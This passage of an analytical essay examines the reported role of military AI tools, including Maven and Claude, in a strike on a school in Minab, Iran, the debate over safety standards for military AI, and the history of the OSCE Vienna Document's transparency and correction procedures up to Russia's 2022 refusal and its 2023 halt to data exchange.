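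Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told the New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and attributed it to ordinary human mistake. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review who listed overreliance on AI as a factor alongside old intelligence and staff cuts, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Headlines saying that the Pentagon blamed AI went too far, because the review was unpublished and AI was one of several factors.

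Both accounts could be true. Maven may have displayed an old record as designed, and planners may have trusted it too readily because it appeared in a modern system. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up such errors.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Outsiders can't test that claim without the Pentagon's findings. Even if it is correct, it doesn't answer the criticism that people relied on the software too much.

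Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven at the time, but accounts of what it did differ. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials who spoke to the New York Times said it did not directly create targets, but helped intelligence officers identify points of interest. Neither account shows that Claude selected or assessed the school. Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). That is plausible, since Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. He also said that a human makes the final decision. If so, the strike would not have broken the company's ban on fully autonomous weapons.

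### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It chose a general from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, to investigate. Members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. If Central Command can hold back a report on its own campaign, appointing an outside investigator is of limited use.

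In July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to keep the Minab school report private until after the 3 November elections, although it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A few days after Bloomberg's report, Hegseth said that the investigation was continuing and that the results would come out when the time came, according to *Хегсет* (2026) by RIA Novosti, Russia's state news agency. O'Connor reported on 26 November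 that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

Parts of the report, such as how the military gathers intelligence on targets, should probably stay secret. A short public summary could still confirm whose missiles hit the school, whether officials ignored a warning and what the military has changed since.

Intelligence analysts also have reason to worry about reporting bad news. CNN reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose outdated target record reportedly led to the Minab strike, had earlier reviewed American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. Its analysis undermined Trump's account of their success and upset Hegseth and the White House, a source said. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The timing doesn't prove that the analysis was the reason, but it would make a cautious analyst hesitate to report similar findings.

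### Has talk of an arms race lowered the standard?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute warned about weak standards for military AI before the war began. They start from the idea that engineers cannot call a system safe enough until society has decided how much risk it will accept. For nuclear power, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought experts should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept.

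Nobody has agreed on a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap, using the fear of losing a race with China to justify rapid military adoption. They call the result "safety revisionism". In traditional engineering, a safety case argues that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In their view, developers have replaced this with general tests of ability and loosely defined red-teaming, which can't show that a model is fit to help choose targets. Corporate secrecy and military classification keep outsiders from checking this.

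They also cite an engineering scale that sets real thresholds. A safety function in the lowest of the scale's four grades fails 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and one in the second-highest grade fails 0.01% to 0.1% of those times. Suppose that 130 of the 13,000 targets in Iran were civilian sites with outdated records, and that a final check had to catch them. A check in the lowest grade would miss between one and 13 of them on average, while one in the second-highest grade would probably catch them all. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 independent cases without a miss to show that a check belonged in the higher grade.

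Khlaaf and West argue convincingly that a threshold is missing, but less convincingly that standards have fallen. They document changes in language and institutions, such as the replacement of a Pentagon task force on AI evaluation with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", but they do not compare measurements of military systems from before and after those changes. The later cuts to the testing office are better support for their case, because they reduced the military's ability to enforce whatever standard it has.

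They also reject average human performance as a safety standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason not to approve software just because it matches an analyst's average score. But a commander choosing between analysts and software still needs to know which makes fewer deadly mistakes.

They worry that technologists will decide how many deaths are acceptable, but in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government insisted that such decisions were its own. That is closer to what Starr wanted, though voters have never seen the limit and so cannot judge it.

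Supporters of faster adoption can reply that delay also causes deaths. This is true of defences against drones, and it could be true of software that recognises schools and hospitals before a strike. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them. This argument is much weaker for Minab. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and the building had been on file for years. Waiting might have let people or ships leave the naval compound, but comparing old and new satellite images would have taken little time.

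### Caution in the Netherlands and Ukraine

Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), two researchers at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, argue in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that armed forces should not speed up AI deployment out of fear of falling behind other countries. They note that technology executives often describe future threats that their own products would solve. They want armed forces to employ enough experts to question such claims, and suggest contracts that let trusted government partners audit a company's system while keeping it closed to competitors.

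This is the advice of two insiders, not official Dutch policy, and the Netherlands is not fighting a war. The Pentagon's principles also call for systems that its staff can audit. The Dutch researchers put more weight on having enough people who know how to audit them, and the Pentagon has been cutting such staff.

Ukraine is under far more pressure than either country, yet Air Force Times found Ukrainian drone companies wary of automatic targeting. One Ukrainian it quoted said the technology catches fewer than half the targets because the enemy camouflages them.

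## The Vienna Document: correction between armies before a war

The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab, and no foreign government has a procedure for demanding them. Armies in Europe once accepted such a procedure for their troop movements. In the Vienna Document, the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, promised to report on their forces, let foreign officers check the reports and explain any movement that alarmed a neighbour. The aim was to keep one army from mistaking another's exercise for an attack. In February 2022, thirteen days before Russia invaded, Ukraine used the procedure to ask why Russian troops were gathering near its border.

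### What the states promised

The Vienna Document dates from 1990. The current version came into force in December 2011 and, according to OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, ended an 11-year deadlock over modernising the document. It covers Central Asia and Europe as far east as the Urals. It is a political agreement, not a treaty, so no court can enforce it.

| Measure | What a state must do | Threshold or quota |
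|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | Report the structure, location, personnel and main weapons of its forces | Every year, by 15 December |
| Advance notice | Announce an exercise at least 42 days ahead | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Observation | Invite every other state to send observers | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspection | Let a foreign team of up to four search a chosen area for up to 48 hours | Three a year, and only one from the same state |
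| Evaluation visit | Show visitors a unit so they can compare it with the yearly report | One a year for every 60 units reported, up to 15 |

Other weapons, and landings from the sea or air, have their own thresholds. The yearly report works as a published assumption because a visitor can prove it wrong, for example by counting 40 tanks where it lists 30. However, the quotas are small for a country of Russia's size. Three inspections of 48 hours each give all the other states combined six days a year in the areas they find suspicious.

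The document's correction mechanism is in Chapter III, which deals with unusual and unscheduled movements of forces outside their normal peacetime locations, if they are militarily significant. It has four steps:

1. A worried state asks for an explanation, and every other state gets a copy.
2. The state it asked must reply within 48 hours, again with copies to all.
3. If the reply doesn't satisfy the first state, it can call a meeting with the other within 48 hours. Other interested states may attend.
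4. Either of them can then call a meeting of all 57 states, also within 48 hours, which may recommend ways to calm the situation and stop the activity.

The procedure can therefore take as little as six days. It gives the worried state the right to an answer by a deadline, which most critics of companies and governments lack. But the document does not specify how complete the answer must be, and the final meeting can only make recommendations.

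### The calmer years

The system was routine for most of its history, so there are few stories about it. Von Arx (2012), in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, credited it and two related treaties with creating "a culture of openness and transparency between states". He had worked on the document within the OSCE, so he was hardly neutral, but states did keep sending each other data and inspectors.

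The inspections continued during the first year of fighting in Ukraine. By October 2014, 27 states had taken part in 19 checks in Ukraine, and 11 states, including Ukraine, had taken part in five checks in Russia, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. Ukraine also invited unarmed OSCE personnel to observe its military activity, starting in Odesa. They could not enter Crimea, which Russia had seized, or other areas outside the Ukrainian government's control. The checks could still disprove false claims about the Ukrainian army, but they could not cover the areas where outsiders most needed them.

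### 300 soldiers below the limit

Russia holds a large exercise called Zapad ("West") every four years. For the September 2017 exercise, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have obliged them to invite observers from every OSCE state. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* gives the breakdown as 7,200 Belarusians and 3,000 Russians in Belarus, and 2,500 troops in Russia. Belarus gave formal notice, as it had to, because the 10,200 troops on its territory exceeded the threshold of 9,000. Russia gave none because it had only 2,500 on its own.

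Outside estimates were much higher. The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* put the total at about 48,000, and NATO (2017) reported estimates of 60,000 to 70,000. Before the exercise, Germany's defence minister had expected 100,000 and Ukraine's defence ministry at least 230,000, according to The Globe Post. Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* called the German figure exaggerated, but it also called the official claim of fewer than 13,000 false.

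Russia had a formal defence, because the document counts the troops in a single exercise under a single command. By NATO's account only about 12,000 troops were in Belarus, which was below the observation threshold. The rest were in Russia, and the Russian government treated their drills as separate events, while NATO considered all the drills one strategic exercise. General Salyukov, the commander of the Russian army, gave some support to NATO's view when he said afterwards that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise".

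NATO is a party to this dispute, but the pattern is visible in the figures that Russia itself announced.

| Exercise | Military district | Troops Russia announced | Outside estimate reported by NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapad 2013 | Western | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | Eastern | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr 2015 | Central | 95,000 | 100,000 to 160,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | Southern | 12,500 | 120,000 |
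| Zapad 2017 | Western | 12,700 | 60,000 to 70,000 |

Russia announced about 100,000 troops in the Eastern and Central districts, which NATO says the document does not cover. In the two districts where the rules applied, it announced just under 13,000 every time. *Zapad-2017*, from the British defence institute RUSI, adds that Russia later gave a figure of 222,000 for Kavkaz 2016. That is far above NATO's number and may include people NATO left out, but either figure would have required observers.

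Belarus did more than the threshold required. It invited observers from seven countries, according to RFE/RL's *Belarus Invites Observers To Monitor 'Zapad 2017' Exercises, But NATO Critical* (2017), and showed about 90 foreign officials parts of the exercise. One of them, Alex Tiersky, described his two-day visit in *Witness to ZAPAD* (2017), written for the Helsinki Commission, the US body that monitors these commitments. Officers briefed the visitors, who then watched tanks, artillery and aircraft fight off an imaginary coalition. Tiersky thought the openness commendable, but he had little chance to judge the exercise's size, which was the question in dispute.

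The exercise ended without an attack on anyone. When some Western estimates proved too high, Russia cited them as evidence of hysteria. NATO answered that nobody should have had to estimate the numbers. This is fair, although the politicians who repeated the highest figures made Russia's accusation easier to make.

### Exercises without warning

The document also exempts an exercise from the 42 days' notice if the troops get no advance warning. A government then has to notify the others only when the exercise begins, and must invite observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. The exemption is sensible, because a surprise test of readiness would be useless if the soldiers could learn of it six weeks earlier. But a test that planners have prepared for months still qualifies, as long as they don't tell the units.

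After President Putin ordered higher readiness in 2013, Russia used the exemption heavily. According to NATO, Russia's chief of staff reported 24 large surprise exercises by November 2017, some reportedly with around 150,000 troops, more than 16 times the threshold for notice. NATO also says Russia used one of these exercises to hide troop movements at the start of the Ukraine crisis in 2014. The Russian think tank PIR Center (2022) suggested that Russia could be more open about these exercises and let foreigners observe them fully.

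Other states tried to close the loopholes. *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, 2012) describes a proposed resolution that called for lower thresholds. Western negotiators pressed for a stronger document in 2016 and 2018, while Russia wanted to keep the 2011 text. OSCE states decide by consensus, so Russia, which gained most from the loopholes, could block the changes.

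### February 2022, day by day

When Russian forces gathered near Ukraine in 2021, Ukraine had already asked for an explanation under Chapter III, and Russia had replied that it had no obligation to give one. Rosa Hernández reports in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) that Russia did accept a Swiss inspection in the border regions of Voronezh and Belgorod. Early in 2022 it stopped hosting inspections and evaluation visits altogether, citing COVID-19, which left other states able to ask questions but not to inspect.

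On Friday 11 February, Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, started the procedure again. He asked Russia for the purpose, exact location and end date of its activities, and for the number and type of units and equipment, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*. The Baltic states had already asked Belarus about Union Resolve 2022, a joint exercise with Russian troops on Belarusian territory. Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022) reported both requests.

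The 48 hours ran out on Sunday 13 February. Kuleba announced that evening that Russia had failed to respond and called for a meeting within the next 48 hours.

Russia says it sent a formal reply on Monday the 14th. On Tuesday its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said Russia was "not conducting any significant military activity" that required notice under the document. She said Chapter III therefore did not apply and Russia would not attend any meetings, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*.

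This argument was poor because Chapter III covers unusual, militarily significant movements, whether or not they need advance notice. Its first step exists because neighbours may disagree about whether a movement qualifies. If the state under suspicion could settle that question by itself, nobody could use the procedure against an unwilling army.

On Wednesday 16 February, 44 states met for consultations without Russia. Ukraine then took the last step, and on Friday 18 February the OSCE's two regular decision-making bodies met jointly, again without Russia. The OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022) records Ukraine's estimate that Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops near Ukraine's border and in Crimea, with more than 1,800 tanks. Russia had said that some units were going home, but Canada said satellite images showed more arriving. Canada also complained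 that Russia routinely inspected other countries while obstructing checks on itself.

At the meeting, which lasted two hours and ten minutes, Ukraine recommended that Russia withdraw the additional troops, disclose their size and structure, and report on the troops it had sent to Belarus. Ukraine's delegation added that Russia would most likely ignore the proposals, and asked other governments to take concrete steps in their own capitals.

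The last active day of the exercise in Belarus was 19 February. That day the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine Conflict Update 2* (2022) forecast that Russia would probably attack before the 21st. Russia invaded a few days later than forecast, on 24 February, partly from Belarus.

### What the refusal was worth

The procedure reached its last step in seven days, almost on schedule, but it did not stop the war. It could hardly have done so, because the Vienna Document is designed for governments that fear a misunderstanding. Russia had decided to attack, and an honest answer would have revealed its plan.

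It did put Russia's refusal on record. Ukraine had asked precise questions that an army on an ordinary exercise could have answered easily, and 44 states saw that Russia would not discuss them. That made it harder to present the build-up as routine, or to claim later that nobody had offered Russia a chance to explain. Governments deciding how to respond also had a common account of the facts, though much of it came from satellites and other sources outside the system.

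The refusal was a weaker warning than it looks now. Russia had also refused in 2021, and no invasion followed for months. If a government that plans to attack refuses nine times in ten, and one that only wants to frighten its neighbour refuses six times in ten, a refusal raises the odds of an attack by only half. The end of inspections was probably a stronger sign, since in 2021 Russia had refused to explain itself but still let Swiss inspectors in. However, the pandemic was a possible innocent reason for ending them.

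### Russia stops reporting

On 16 January 2023, Russia told the other states that it would not supply its yearly data (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023)). Russia wrote that it was refusing because the Czech Republic had suspended its own obligations towards Russia in July 2022 and Ukraine had said it would not take part in the 2023 exchange. Russia argued that both countries would still receive anything it reported. A Russian foreign ministry official told TASS in March that Ukraine's army might use the data.

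No country at war wants to tell its enemy where its units are, and Ukraine had evidently felt the same. But Russia had started the war and had halted inspections before the Czech decision. Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, objected more generally in August 2022 that without trust, verification "becomes a source of intelligence information". Verification always supplies such information, and the states had agreed to exchange it because they did not fully trust each other.

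Most of the other states kept sending data. By February 2023, 50 states had sent theirs on time, and Rosa Hernández lists four more, including Ukraine, as late. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years. Russia also accused 29 states of failing to send some notifications on time. The United States denied the accusation against it.

Russia said it was not renouncing the document, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but related agreements were also failing. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. Russia has also withdrawn from the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe, and NATO states decided to suspend their participation, as Arms Control Today reported.

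Russia does not appear to have resumed the data exchange since. On 5 December 2026, Yulia Zhdanova, its envoy to the arms control talks in Vienna, said that discussing conventional weapons with Western countries was impossible until they dealt with the "root causes" of the crisis in European security, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT's *Дипломат Жданова назвала невозможным диалог о контроле вооружений с Европой* (2026). The next day, in Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026), she doubted whether the OSCE should have any role in a future system, including in checking whether states keep their agreements.
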